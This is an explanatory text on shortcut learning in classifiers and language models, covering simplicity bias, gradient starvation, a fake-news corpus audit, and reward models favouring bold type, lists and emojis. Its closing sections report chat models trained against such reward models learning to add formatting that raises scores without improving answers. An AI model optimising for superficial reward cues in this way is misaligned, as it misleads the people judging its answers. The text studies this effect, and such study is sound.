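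## Why training favours an artifact over the content

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce its errors on the training texts. The usual measure of error, called the loss, is cross-entropy, the average of −log p over these texts, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. Gradient descent, the standard method, repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

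The loss depends only on the predictions, not on how the model arrives at them. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, discuss a thought experiment in which a network studies a book of chess games where a red arrow marks the best move in each position. The network can learn to play chess or to follow the arrows. Both bring the training loss to zero, but only learning chess helps in a game without arrows. If following the arrows gave the right move more often than the network's own chess did, the loss would favour following the arrows.

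### A worked example with two cues

Suppose half the stories in a corpus are by people (y = +1) and half by language models (y = −1). The cue a is +1 if a story has curly quotation marks and −1 if it has straight ones. The content cue c is +1 if the plot contains flashbacks and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose also a agrees with the label in 95% of the stories, c agrees with it in 80%, and the two cues are independent within each class.

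Because the classes are equally large, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a story is human as a product of two ratios:

P(y = +1 | a, c) / P(y = −1 | a, c) = P(a | +1) / P(a | −1) × P(c | +1) / P(c | −1).

Curly marks multiply the odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19 and straight marks divide them by 19. For flashbacks the factor is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds = 2.94a + 1.39c.

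No other function of the two cues has a lower expected loss on this corpus, so training should approach these weights. Since 2.94 is larger than 1.39, the sum always has the same sign as a. The table shows what this means for the four kinds of story.

| Quotation marks point to | Content points to | Share of stories | Probability given to the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct label | correct label | 76% | 98.7% |
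| correct label | wrong label | 19% | 82.6% |
| wrong label | correct label | 4% | 17.4% |
| wrong label | wrong label | 1% | 1.3% |

The model is right in the first two rows, which make up 95% of the corpus. The content affects its confidence but never its decision. In the 23% of stories where the cues disagree, it follows the quotation marks, which is sensible on this corpus because the marks are right in 19 of every 23 such stories.

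Suppose someone then uses the model on stories from another source without retraining it. If the quotation marks there have nothing to do with the author, its accuracy falls to 50%. If the convention is reversed, so that a agrees with the label in only 5% of stories, its accuracy falls to 5%. A model that used c alone would have scored 80% in all three settings. But it would have scored lower than the first model on the original test set, so a developer who compared them there would have chosen the wrong one. Following the marks is more accurate than using c only when the marks agree with the label in more than 80% of stories.

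Therefore, only the stories where the cues disagree reveal a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) formally defines one feature as a shortcut relative to another if performance on conflicting examples shows that the model wrongly relies more on the first.

Real stories contain many content cues, which together can sometimes outweigh an artifact. Two independent cues as strong as c would add up to 2.77, less than the 2.94 for the quotation marks, but three would add up to 4.16 and override the quotation marks whenever all three agreed. In practice, content cues tend to overlap, so each one adds less than it would if they were independent.

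### Simple features come first

The example assumes that training finds the best weight for every cue. A neural network may not find those weights, because it learns some features much sooner than others. A curly quotation mark is a single character, but to recognise a flashback, the model has to relate events that may be pages apart.

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple decision rules. Many researchers regard it as a reason why large networks work well on new data, since a simple rule is less likely to fit the accidents of a training set. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed how strong this bias can be. The paper measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. The simplest feature in the study needs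 only one threshold, with positive examples on one side and negative examples on the other. The complex features have alternating bands of positive and negative examples, so a classifier needs several thresholds.

In an experiment by Shah and colleagues, each example was a list of 50 numbers. One was a simple feature that predicted the label with 95% accuracy, and the other 49 were complex, seven-band features that each predicted it perfectly. The researchers trained six networks of different sizes, searching over several training settings, and all six scored about 94% or 95% on new data. When the researchers scrambled the simple feature in the test examples, accuracy fell to 50%, so the networks were relying on it alone. Networks of the same sizes reached 100% when the simple feature was removed from the training data, so the original networks could have learned the complex ones.

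This result goes further than the worked example, where training favoured the artifact because it was the better predictor on the corpus. These networks relied more on the worse predictor, and as a result they performed worse even on ordinary test data.

Shah and colleagues also proved a theorem for a simpler case, in which a network with one hidden layer learns from data with one simple feature, one three-band feature and random noise. Both features predict the label perfectly. After a fixed number of training steps, the weights on the simple feature are very likely to be far larger than those on the three-band feature, which have barely changed from their starting values. The theorem doesn't cover the preference for a less accurate feature, which is an experimental finding. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later gave a more general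 definition of a feature and established the bias for the same class of networks.

In the experiment that came closest to using natural data, Shah and colleagues trained four standard image networks on two classes of images. Each image in one class had a handwritten zero above a photograph of a car, and each image in the other had a handwritten one above a photograph of a truck. The networks used only the digits, so changing the vehicles had no effect on their predictions. Yet one of these networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

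### How one cue slows the learning of another

Part of the explanation is that a cue which already predicts the label leaves little error from which the model could learn another. The worked example shows the size of the effect. With cross-entropy loss, gradient descent changes the weight of c in proportion to the average of

(1 − p) × y × c,

where p is again the probability of the correct label. At the start the model is guessing, so 1 − p is 0.5 for every story. The average of y × c is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which makes the gradient 0.30. Now suppose that the model has learned the quotation marks first and has given them their full weight of 2.94. The average of 1 − p has dropped to 0.095, and the gradient for the content is 0.095 × 0.6 = 0.057, less than a fifth of what it was.

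In this example, the content cue still reaches its proper weight eventually, because the quotation marks are wrong in 5% of stories and the resulting errors keep increasing the weight of c. If the marks were always right, the errors would shrink towards zero as the model grew more confident, and so would the gradient for the content.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. They considered a class in which every example has one feature and only some also have a second. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one identifies the class with certainty. They proved an upper limit on how confident the network can be about an example that has only the second feature. If one example in ten has the second feature, and training stops when the network is 99.99% confident about the first,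 the limit is 72%. The proof requires strong assumptions, including that a straight boundary can separate the classes and that examples from different classes activate different neurons from the start.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also tested the idea on photographs of cats and dogs. They made all the dogs brighter and all the cats darker, then trained a network on the altered photographs. It classified 100% of the altered test images correctly but only 43.2% of the originals, which is worse than guessing if the two animals are equally common. They conclude that brightness had starved all the other features. The scores show that the network relied on brightness, but not whether it had failed to learn about ears and whiskers or had learned something about them that brightness outweighed.

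Pezeshki and colleagues later defined the term precisely. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in a two-class task with two features of unequal strength whose learning is linked. The proof holds for very wide networks, whose output is approximately a linear function of their weights. In a small demonstration with points on a plane, shifting the data slightly let a straight line separate the two classes, and the network then ignored one of the two dimensions. It still did so when they trained it for longer, changed the optimiser or added common forms of regularisation.

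Their experiment with coloured digits closely resembles the worked example. A network had to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The researchers had deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so a digit's shape could predict its label at most 75% of the time. Its colour, red or green, agreed with the label in 90% of one part of the training data and 80% of the other, but in only 10% of the test data. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 91.1% on the training data and 23.7% on the test data. A network trained on grey digits scored about 73% on both.

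If the two parts of the training data were equally large, a model that always followed the colour would score 85% in training and 10% on the test. The real network did better on both, so it had presumably memorised some training images and used shape to some extent. A modified loss that weakens the starvation effect raised the test score to 68.4%. The network trained with this loss had still learned the colour, which supports Pezeshki and colleagues' view that the harm comes less from learning an artifact than from failing to learn anything else.

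They add that starvation can be useful. When the strongest features still predict well on new data, neglecting the weaker ones protects a network from overfitting.

### Predictive features and available ones

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated two properties that earlier studies had often conflated. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. They generated data with two hidden features and varied both properties independently. They made a feature more available by amplifying it, which means giving it a larger range of values or repeating it in more places.

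Hermann and colleagues then compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. They defined shortcut bias as any reliance on the more available feature beyond that classifier's. The comparison matters because the corpus often justifies some reliance on an artifact, as with the quotation marks above.

When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more heavily on the more available one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and almost absent in linear models. A linear classifier would therefore learn roughly the weights of the worked example, while a deep network might rely on the quotation marks even more than those weights imply.

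The theory points the same way. Hermann and colleagues proved that in their setting a linear network is exactly neutral towards availability, while a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (a common type of artificial neuron) is not. The result for ReLU networks depends on several approximations, including a very wide network and a simplified formula for how it learns. Under these approximations, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product

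a × μ,

where a is now the feature's amplification and μ increases with its predictivity. For a feature that is right 95% of the time, μ is 1.64, and for one that is right 80% of the time it is 0.84. The weaker feature would therefore need to be about twice as available as the stronger one to have more influence.

By this definition, quotation marks in fiction should be highly available, since they appear on almost every page. But Hermann and colleagues tested only generated vectors and images, not text. In one image experiment, the sizes of a circle and a square determined how available their colours were, and the network favoured the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive. In another, networks had to recognise birds against backgrounds of land or water. They relied on the background more than its predictivity justified, and they did better on birds with misleading backgrounds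 when the researchers shrank the background or removed its colour.

In real data, a shortcut's availability may be harder to separate from its correlation with the true label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures availability in trained networks and reports that it rises with this correlation.

### Evidence from language models

The theorems above are about small or idealised networks, and most of the experiments use images. A few recent experiments with language models suggest that similar effects occur in text, though none measures simplicity or availability in the same way.

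*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open language model, to judge the sentiment of restaurant reviews. A particular concept was correlated with sentiment in the training reviews. When the correlation was reversed in the test reviews, the model did worse than one trained without it. Tags that named the concepts in each review made the correlation easier to learn. This fits the idea that availability matters for text, because the tags make explicit what the model would otherwise have to work out from the wording.

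*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. The researchers added a signal that agreed with the correct answer throughout training, such as whether the final answer came at an odd or even position in the text. When they removed this correlation, the models' answers often still matched the signal. The position signal is close to a formatting artifact because position is unrelated to the problem's content.

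A shortcut can also stop a language model from learning the intended task. In the path-star task, a model has to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint. During training, it sees the correct path up to each point, so it can predict most of the next steps by looking up which node is connected to the last one. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes this shortcut as absorbing the supervision the model needs to learn to search. The mechanism resembles gradient starvation, but it doesn't involve a dataset artifact, because the connections are relevant to the task and the model uses them in the wrong way.

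### How few examples are enough

The artifacts in the previous examples affected most or all of the training data. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) asked how rare an artifact can be and still affect a model. They used three image collections, each with 50,000 or 60,000 training images. In each collection, they chose a target class and added a fixed pattern, such as a small square in a corner or faint noise over the whole image, to some images of that class. They altered between zero and 5,000 images, or at most 1,000 in the smallest collection.

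To measure the effect, they added the same pattern to test images and recorded how often the predicted probability of the target class rose by more than 0.1. With the strongest noise pattern, altering one to three training images was enough to increase this frequency significantly in all six combinations of collection and target class that they report in detail. Patterns spread over the whole image generally had more effect than small, local ones.

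Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed. On handwritten digits, for example, it stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% across all the networks.

These results seem to conflict with the theorem of Tachet des Combes and colleagues, in which a network fails to learn rare features, but the two studies measure different things. A rise of 0.1 in a probability need not change the predicted class, and accuracy on test images with the pattern began to drop more noticeably only at around 10 to 100 altered images. The noise pattern was also large and easy to detect, so it may have been available enough to make up for its rarity.

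Yang and colleagues also tested patterns that occur naturally. They used photographs of objects in six settings, such as autumn or water, and removed one setting from the training data except for a few images of a single class. Ten such images were enough in five of nine trials to significantly increase how often the network assigned other objects in that setting to that class.

They point out that their findings may not extend beyond images. If they did extend to text, a conversion error in a few dozen novels could affect a model trained on tens of thousands. But we can't assume the same numbers apply, because a single stray character is a much smaller part of a novel than a noise pattern is of a small image.

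### Shortcuts learned from a prompt

A large language model can also pick up a shortcut without any training on the corpus. With in-context learning, a user puts a few solved examples in the prompt, followed by a new case. The model's weights stay the same, but it draws on the examples and their answers when it processes the new case, so any pattern in them can influence its prediction. If all the human stories in a prompt have curly quotation marks and all the machine stories have straight ones, a rule about punctuation fits the examples as well as a rule about content does.

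Short prompts are especially likely to contain such accidents. An irrelevant feature with two equally likely values has a one in eight chance of matching the labels of four examples perfectly, either directly or in reverse. Among a hundred independent features of this kind, about twelve would match. With eight examples, the chance falls to one in 128, and on average fewer than one of the hundred would match.

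More examples do not help if all of them are ambiguous. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested two language models on prompts with two, four or eight examples, which either identified the intended rule or left it ambiguous. Accuracy was consistently higher with the identifying examples, and the gap generally grew with the number of examples.

A few clear examples can outweigh a larger number of ambiguous ones. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) examined Gemma-2 2B, a small open model, on prompts with ten examples. Three fitted only the intended task, while seven also fitted a simpler rule, copying the input. For instance, "cut" followed by "cut" could mean "give the past tense" or "repeat the word". The model still answered correctly 95% of the time.

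The researchers then looked for the connections inside the model that made this possible. When they left out the ones that carry information from one example to another, accuracy fell to 56%, and most of the wrong answers were copies of the input. Restoring some of these connections raised accuracy to 68%. The model apparently uses the examples to interpret each other, and when it can't, it often uses the shortcut instead. This is encouraging for prompts with a few counterexamples, but it doesn't help when every example fits the artifact.

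Models don't always gain this ability to compare examples. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (*In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, 2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, specifically to learn classification tasks from examples in their input. Models trained with the conventional method were susceptible to spurious features in those examples.

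*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024), a survey, reports that larger models are often more prone to shortcuts than smaller ones. One explanation in the survey is that larger models are better at learning new associations between inputs and labels from a prompt. The same ability would make them better at learning an accidental association, such as one between curly quotation marks and human authors. The survey's findings may not hold for the much stronger models released since.

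## What a learned artifact does to predictions

Fake-news detectors trained on the popular ISOT corpus illustrate what artifacts do to predictions. The corpus contains 21,417 real articles from Reuters and 23,481 fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Detectors regularly score above 0.98 on it, which is suspicious because judging whether an article is true usually takes evidence from outside the text.

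In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) audited the corpus to find out what detectors learn from it. The paper is a single-author preprint, so its findings deserve some caution, but the code is public and the experiments are simple to repeat.

### The ISOT fake-news corpus

Each article comes with a subject field, and the two classes have no subject in common. The real articles have the subjects "politicsNews" and "worldnews", while the fake ones have six others, such as "left-news" and "Middle-east". A classifier that saw only this field, and none of the text, reached an F1 score of 1.000. The two parts of F1 are precision (the share of "fake" labels that are correct) and recall (the share of fake articles found):

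F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The text also reveals the label, because the agency name "(Reuters)" appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, usually in the dateline at the start. The corpus contains thousands of duplicates, nearly all of them fake. After a random split, 19.37% of the test documents occurred word for word in the training set, so a model could classify them from memory.

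To measure the effect of these leaks, Verma trained a logistic regression on the words and word pairs in each title and article, without the subject field. A script first lowercased the text and replaced digits and punctuation with spaces, so quotation marks could not affect the result. This classifier had an F1 of 0.9935. Removing the duplicates lowered F1 by 0.0070, and removing the agency name lowered it by 0.0049. With both removed, F1 was still 0.9814.

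The fall was this small because other cues could take the place of the agency name. The classifier may still have used the name when it was present. The words with the largest weights included "said" and the names of weekdays, which are typical of Reuters reports, and "video", "featured", "image" and "getty", which are typical of web pages. Some of the web words probably come from picture captions that stayed in the text during extraction.

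Verma then deleted the strongest words and trained the classifier again. It scored 0.960 without the top 100 words and still scored 0.926 without the top 1,000. It also reached 0.933 with only 543 training articles. Verma concludes that the shortcut is a whole style of writing, which filtering out words cannot remove. But topic must also play a part, because nearly half of the real articles are world news, and "Obama", "Hillary" and "GOP" were among the twenty strongest words.

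### New topics and changed class proportions

If a detector has learned the topics and styles of particular sources, it should do worse on other topics. To test this, Verma trained detectors on real articles about politics and fake articles from three of the six fake-news subjects, then tested them on real articles about world news and fake articles from the other three subjects. In another test, Verma kept all topics but trained on older articles and tested on newer ones.

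The table compares two detectors. The linear model is a passive-aggressive classifier, which did best of four simple classifiers. It changes its weights only when an article falls on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. DistilBERT is a small transformer with about 66 million weights.

| Detector | Test articles | F1 | F1 at original class proportions | Average precision | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
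| Linear | random sample | 0.9905 | 0.9905 | 0.9995 | 0.9995 |
| Linear | new topics | 0.8067 | 0.9427 | 0.9475 | 0.9872 |
| Linear | later dates | 0.9774 | 0.9914 | 0.9964 | 0.9993 |
| DistilBERT | random sample | 0.9993 | 0.9993 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| DistilBERT | new topics | 0.2592 | 0.6886 | 0.8711 | 0.9654 |
| DistilBERT | later dates | 0.9922 | 0.9985 | 0.9999 | 1.0000 |

On new topics, the linear model's F1 fell by 18.4 points, but most of this fall comes from a change in class proportions. Fake articles made up 46.1% of the random test set and only 11.9% of the new-topic set. Let π be the share of fake articles, R the recall, and E the share of real articles that the model labels fake. Then

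precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)E).

On the new topics, the model flagged 95% of fake articles (R = 0.95) and, by calculation, about 5.5% of real ones (E ≈ 0.055). When 11.9% of articles are fake, these rates give a precision of 0.70, so three in ten warnings are false alarms. When 46.1% are fake, the same rates give a precision of 0.94.

Verma confirmed this by discarding real articles at random until the new-topic set had the original proportions. F1 rose to 0.9427, recovering about three quarters of the drop (13.6 of 18.4 points). The other 4.8 points reflect more frequent errors on new topics, where the model labelled 5.5% of real articles fake, compared with about 0.6% in the random sample.

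The last two columns of the table, average precision and ROC-AUC, don't depend on the score threshold that separates real from fake. Both use the model's scores to rank the articles from most to least likely to be fake. Precision at a fake article is the share of fakes among the articles from the top of the ranking down to and including it, and average precision is the mean of these values. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake article ranks above a randomly chosen real one, so a random ranking would average 0.5.

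On new topics, the linear model got worse at telling real articles from fake ones, but by less than the fall in average precision from 0.9995 to 0.9475 suggests. When fake articles are rare, each real article that ranks too high lowers average precision by more. ROC-AUC doesn't have this problem, and it fell only from 0.9995 to 0.9872. Verma is therefore not quite right to treat the fall in average precision as a loss that class proportions can't explain.

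The later dates barely affected either detector. Reuters and the other outlets presumably kept their styles over the period, so the shortcut continued to work.

### A different corpus

The hardest test used LIAR, a collection of short political statements rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. Verma reduced its six ratings to real and fake, trained the detectors on all of ISOT, and tested them on 1,267 statements. ROC-AUC was 0.54 for logistic regression, 0.56 for the passive-aggressive classifier and 0.57 for DistilBERT. All three were less accurate than always predicting "real", which is correct 56% of the time.

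The detectors evidently learned almost nothing from ISOT that helps to judge these statements. The reason is less certain, because the statements average 18 words and the ISOT articles about 415, so the test changed the kind of text as well as its source. Verma also doesn't report how well a detector trained on LIAR itself would do. If it also did poorly, the difficulty of LIAR would explain part of the failure.

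### Whether a stronger model relies more on the artifact

DistilBERT beat the linear model on the random sample but did much worse on new topics, where it labelled about 77% of the real articles fake, according to Verma's figures. This failure did not show up during training, because the validation set, the articles set aside for choosing the best version of the model, came from the same topics as the training data. DistilBERT's F1 on that set was 0.9995. Four more training runs from different random starting points gave similar results.

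Verma concludes that extra capacity made the model exploit the shortcut more efficiently. This would fit the finding of Hermann and colleagues that deeper networks favour easily available features more strongly. But the experiment can't establish it, because the two detectors did not read the same text. DistilBERT received the punctuation and digits that the linear model never saw. (It did not see capital letters, since the version in the experiment converts everything to lower case.)

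DistilBERT's richer input could explain its failure, because a cue that helps on familiar topics may mislead on others. Verma rules this out, arguing that the richer input could only have helped. Punctuation may not be the cause, since Reuters presumably punctuates politics and world news alike. Training DistilBERT on the same bare words as the linear model would show whether the richer input contributed to the failure.

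DistilBERT also read only the first 256 tokens of each article. Verma repeated the experiment with 512 tokens on the random sample, where nothing had gone wrong, but not on the new topics. Even simple classifiers with identical input differed considerably on new topics. Average precision was 0.9475 for the passive-aggressive classifier and 0.9018 for logistic regression, a larger gap than the one between logistic regression and DistilBERT. At the original class proportions, however, DistilBERT's F1 was far below theirs.

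Experiments with planted shortcuts are also evidence against a simple rule about capacity. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) added seven kinds of shortcut to existing datasets. In Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, for example, they inserted "honestly" into 0% of one-star reviews, 25% of two-star reviews, and so on up to 100% of five-star reviews. They trained models to predict the rating and tested them on two sets, one with the same pattern and one with the pattern reversed.

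Some of their shortcuts were much subtler than a single word. A language model rewrote reviews in a formal or casual register, or in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway. In beer reviews, where the task was to predict the rating for palate (how the beer feels in the mouth), the shortcuts were added comments on aroma or appearance. The table gives the fall in macro-F1 points from the normal to the reversed test set. The first five rows are for Yelp and the last two for beer.

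| Shortcut | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "honestly" | 31.0 | 4.2 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
| Any of 15 similar expressions | 20.3 | 5.9 | 14.2 | 1.0 |
| A country or a city | 33.4 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| Formal or casual register | 21.5 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 25.1 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway | 33.4 | 5.4 | 13.4 | 8.4 |
| Comments on aroma or appearance | 12.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
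| Opinion of the aroma | 21.1 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 22.6 |

DistilBERT derives from BERT, and the Llama models are many times larger than BERT. Zhou and colleagues also planted the five Yelp shortcuts in a dataset of emotions, for twelve tests in all. The Llama models' performance fell by less than BERT's in 33 of the 36 comparisons. If greater capacity always meant greater reliance on a shortcut, the Llama models' performance should have fallen by more.

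Larger models weren't necessarily more robust either. Llama 2 13B's score fell further than Llama 2 7B's in at least eight of the twelve tests. Some of the smaller falls may also have occurred because the model learned the task less well to begin with. With the countries and cities, for instance, Llama 2 7B scored only 0.459 on the normal Yelp test set, compared with 0.652 for BERT.

On the emotions dataset, style shortcuts lowered the Llama models' scores more than any other kind. Register and author each caused a drop of 31 to 37 points. A fiction corpus that takes each class from a few authors creates the same kind of shortcut.

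Training on the biased data probably matters more than size. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite true and false texts from 16 misinformation datasets. They linked features such as a formal tone or simple words to one class in the training data and to the other class in the test data. The average accuracy of detectors built on BERT fell from 78.1% to 8.8% when the cue was tone and to 7.0% when it was word choice. Accuracy this far below 50% means the detectors followed the planted cue in nearly every case.

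Wan and colleagues also asked two language models, Mistral and Llama 3, to judge the texts without training on these datasets. The models had no opportunity to learn the planted link, so their accuracy hardly changed, but it was only 53.9% and 58.8% to begin with.

A detector can also learn a planted cue only if the cue is visible in the text. When the rewriting model imitated people of different ages or genders, BERT's accuracy stayed above 73%. Human judges could hardly tell which age or gender the model had tried to imitate, so the rewritten text probably contained few such cues.

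All the models in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier. The results show that larger models can learn subtle shortcuts from training data, but not how strongly 2026 models would learn them.

### Sentence patterns linked to subject areas

Models that answer questions can learn shortcuts too. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) studies sentence patterns, defined as sequences of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, noun. If a model always sees geography questions in one pattern, it may use the pattern to work out what kind of answer to give. It might then answer "France" to a question about the food in Paris that has the same pattern.

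One study fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 21,606 simple facts, such as the country a place belongs to or the genre of a book. Each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern, which stated only that two things were associated so that the wording would not reveal the subject area. The study then tested the models on the same kinds of fact, presenting each with either the pattern it had in training or one from another subject area.

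| Wording of the prompt | 1B, familiar pattern | 1B, other pattern | 13B, familiar pattern | 13B, other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Key words replaced by synonyms | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Key words replaced by antonyms | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words of the same parts of speech | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

Changing the pattern more than halved accuracy on the training wording, even though the vague sentences meant much the same. The 13-billion-parameter model did no better than the 1-billion-parameter one. Replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference as long as the pattern was familiar. The models' predictions clearly depended little on the sentence's claim about the two things.

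The last row complicates this explanation. If the sequence of parts of speech were enough, the models should also have succeeded with random words arranged in that sequence, but they mostly failed. So the shortcut seems to be the pattern together with some of its usual words. Shaib and colleagues interpret the failure as a sign that the models separate form from meaning once a sentence stops being fluent, which is also possible.

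Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models on tasks from FlanV2, a collection of instructions with fixed templates, and found that a pattern could affect whether a chat model refused a request. On a sentiment task with synonyms, GPT-4o scored 0.69 with familiar templates and 0.36 with others, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 with both. They call their results for these two models speculative, because nobody outside the companies knows whether FlanV2 was in the training data. They did not test reasoning models.

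Another weakness is how the researchers sorted the templates. They couldn't inspect every model's training data, so they counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with its original wording, and as unfamiliar if it answered wrongly. A model that fails on one wording will often fail again when a few words are replaced with synonyms, whatever the reason for its failure, so this sorting made some drop almost certain. The fine-tuning experiment is better evidence because the researchers chose the patterns themselves.

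### Length, lists and bold type in reward models

A reward model scores answers during the training of a chat model. It learns from pairs of answers to the same request, each with a label that records which answer a person or another model preferred. The usual formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Any feature more common in preferred answers can raise the score, even if it adds nothing to the content.

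Length is the best-known example. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong et al., 2024) compared preferred and rejected answers in several datasets. In 49,865 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two chat models' answers, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, where GPT-4 was the judge, the averages were 325 and 239. These figures don't prove a bias, because a longer answer may contain more useful information.

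For other features, Zhang and colleagues separated format from content. For each format, such as bold type, they collected 200 answers that used it, made a copy of each without it, and used seven preference models to compare the two versions. The table shows how often each model favoured the version with the format, counting a tie as half. A model unaffected by the format should score about 50%.

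| Preference model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 | 75.0 |
| Pairwise-model | 97.0 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.3 | 84.8 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 62.0 |
| Zephyr | 37.5 | 50.0 | 26.5 | 72.0 | 58.0 |

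Six of the seven models strongly favoured bold type. Zhang and colleagues mostly discuss preference rates above 50%, but a very low rate is also a bias. FsfairX favoured the version with emojis only 15% of the time, so training a language model on its scores would presumably discourage emojis.

These percentages measure how consistently a model favours a format, not how strongly. A reward model that adds a tiny bonus for bold type would choose the bold version almost every time when everything else is equal, but better content could easily outweigh the bonus. Zhang and colleagues give two examples where format changed the outcome, which show that such reversals happen but not how often. In one, both answers correctly calculated the length of a building's shadow, and GPT-4 preferred the answer with the more rigorous notation. After the researchers put parts of the other answer in bold, GPT-4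 preferred that one.

### How little biased data is enough

Zhang and colleagues also measured how many biased examples it takes to create a preference for a format. They started with 71,600 pairs of answers and removed those that contained bold type or lists. They then added a few pairs where the preferred answer had the format and the rejected answer was the same text without it, and trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B on the mixture.

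| Share of added pairs | Bold version favoured | List version favoured |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

A share of 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs, and 0.14% is at most about 100. With 200 test pairs, chance can move a result by three or four points, so it may explain the first increase for bold type. The other increases are too large to be explained by chance.

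The added pairs were probably so effective because the answers in each pair differed only in bold type, and the model could predict the label only by giving bold type a higher score. The remaining data could not correct this, since they no longer contained any bold type. In an ordinary preference dataset, format and content vary together, so the same number of formatted answers might have less effect.

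### What the bias does to a chat model

A biased reward model matters because a chat model learns from its scores, often through direct preference optimisation (DPO). In Zhang and colleagues' first experiment, Llama 3 8B wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 requests, and a reward model picked the best and worst. DPO then made the chat model more likely to write answers like the best and less likely to write answers like the worst.

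The original chat model already used a lot of bold type and lists. After DPO it used more, whichever of four reward models had chosen the answers, including the one whose training data contained neither format. The increase was larger with the reward models trained on added pairs.

The effect was stronger when the chat model kept writing new answers during training and the reward model kept scoring them. For this comparison, Zhang and colleagues started from an earlier version of Llama 3 8B with a weaker bias toward formatting. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and a repeated form of DPO both led to more bold type and lists than a single round of DPO. After one round with 20,000 requests, repeated DPO had produced about as much bias as ordinary DPO with 60,000, and the bias then increased further.

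The mechanism resembles the one that makes a classifier learn easy cues first. Adding a list is easier for a chat model than finding a better answer, so if both raise the score, training will reinforce the list. Further rounds of training can increase the formatting, because the reward model again gives higher scores to the more heavily formatted answers.

Format can also distort comparisons between chat models. Zhang and colleagues ranked several models with an ordinary reward model and again with one trained to ignore bold type and lists. Switching to the second reward model moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet up two places and Llama 3 70B down three. Both reward models were based on Llama, which may have affected the rankings in other ways.

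### When a liking for a format is a real preference

Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and bold type can help someone find the answer in a long text. If the people who will use a chat model prefer answers formatted this way even when the content is the same, a reward model that favours such answers has learned a real preference. As with "amazing" in film reviews, whether the correlation is spurious depends on what the model will be used for.

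A preference is easier to dismiss as an artifact when only the labeller has it. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to choose answers with emojis and links, while human judges did not. A reward model trained on GPT-4's choices would teach a chat model to add emojis and links that its users didn't ask for.

Human preferences for length and lists are harder to judge, because readers may treat a format as a sign of something else they want. A long answer looks thorough, and a link suggests that the writer checked a source. If the extra length turns out to be repetition, or the link leads nowhere, the reader would probably no longer prefer the answer.

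Preferences also vary with the request. Someone who wants numbered steps in a recipe is unlikely to want them in a short story. A reward model that gives every list the same bonus has turned a real preference into a shortcut, because it also rewards lists where readers don't want them.

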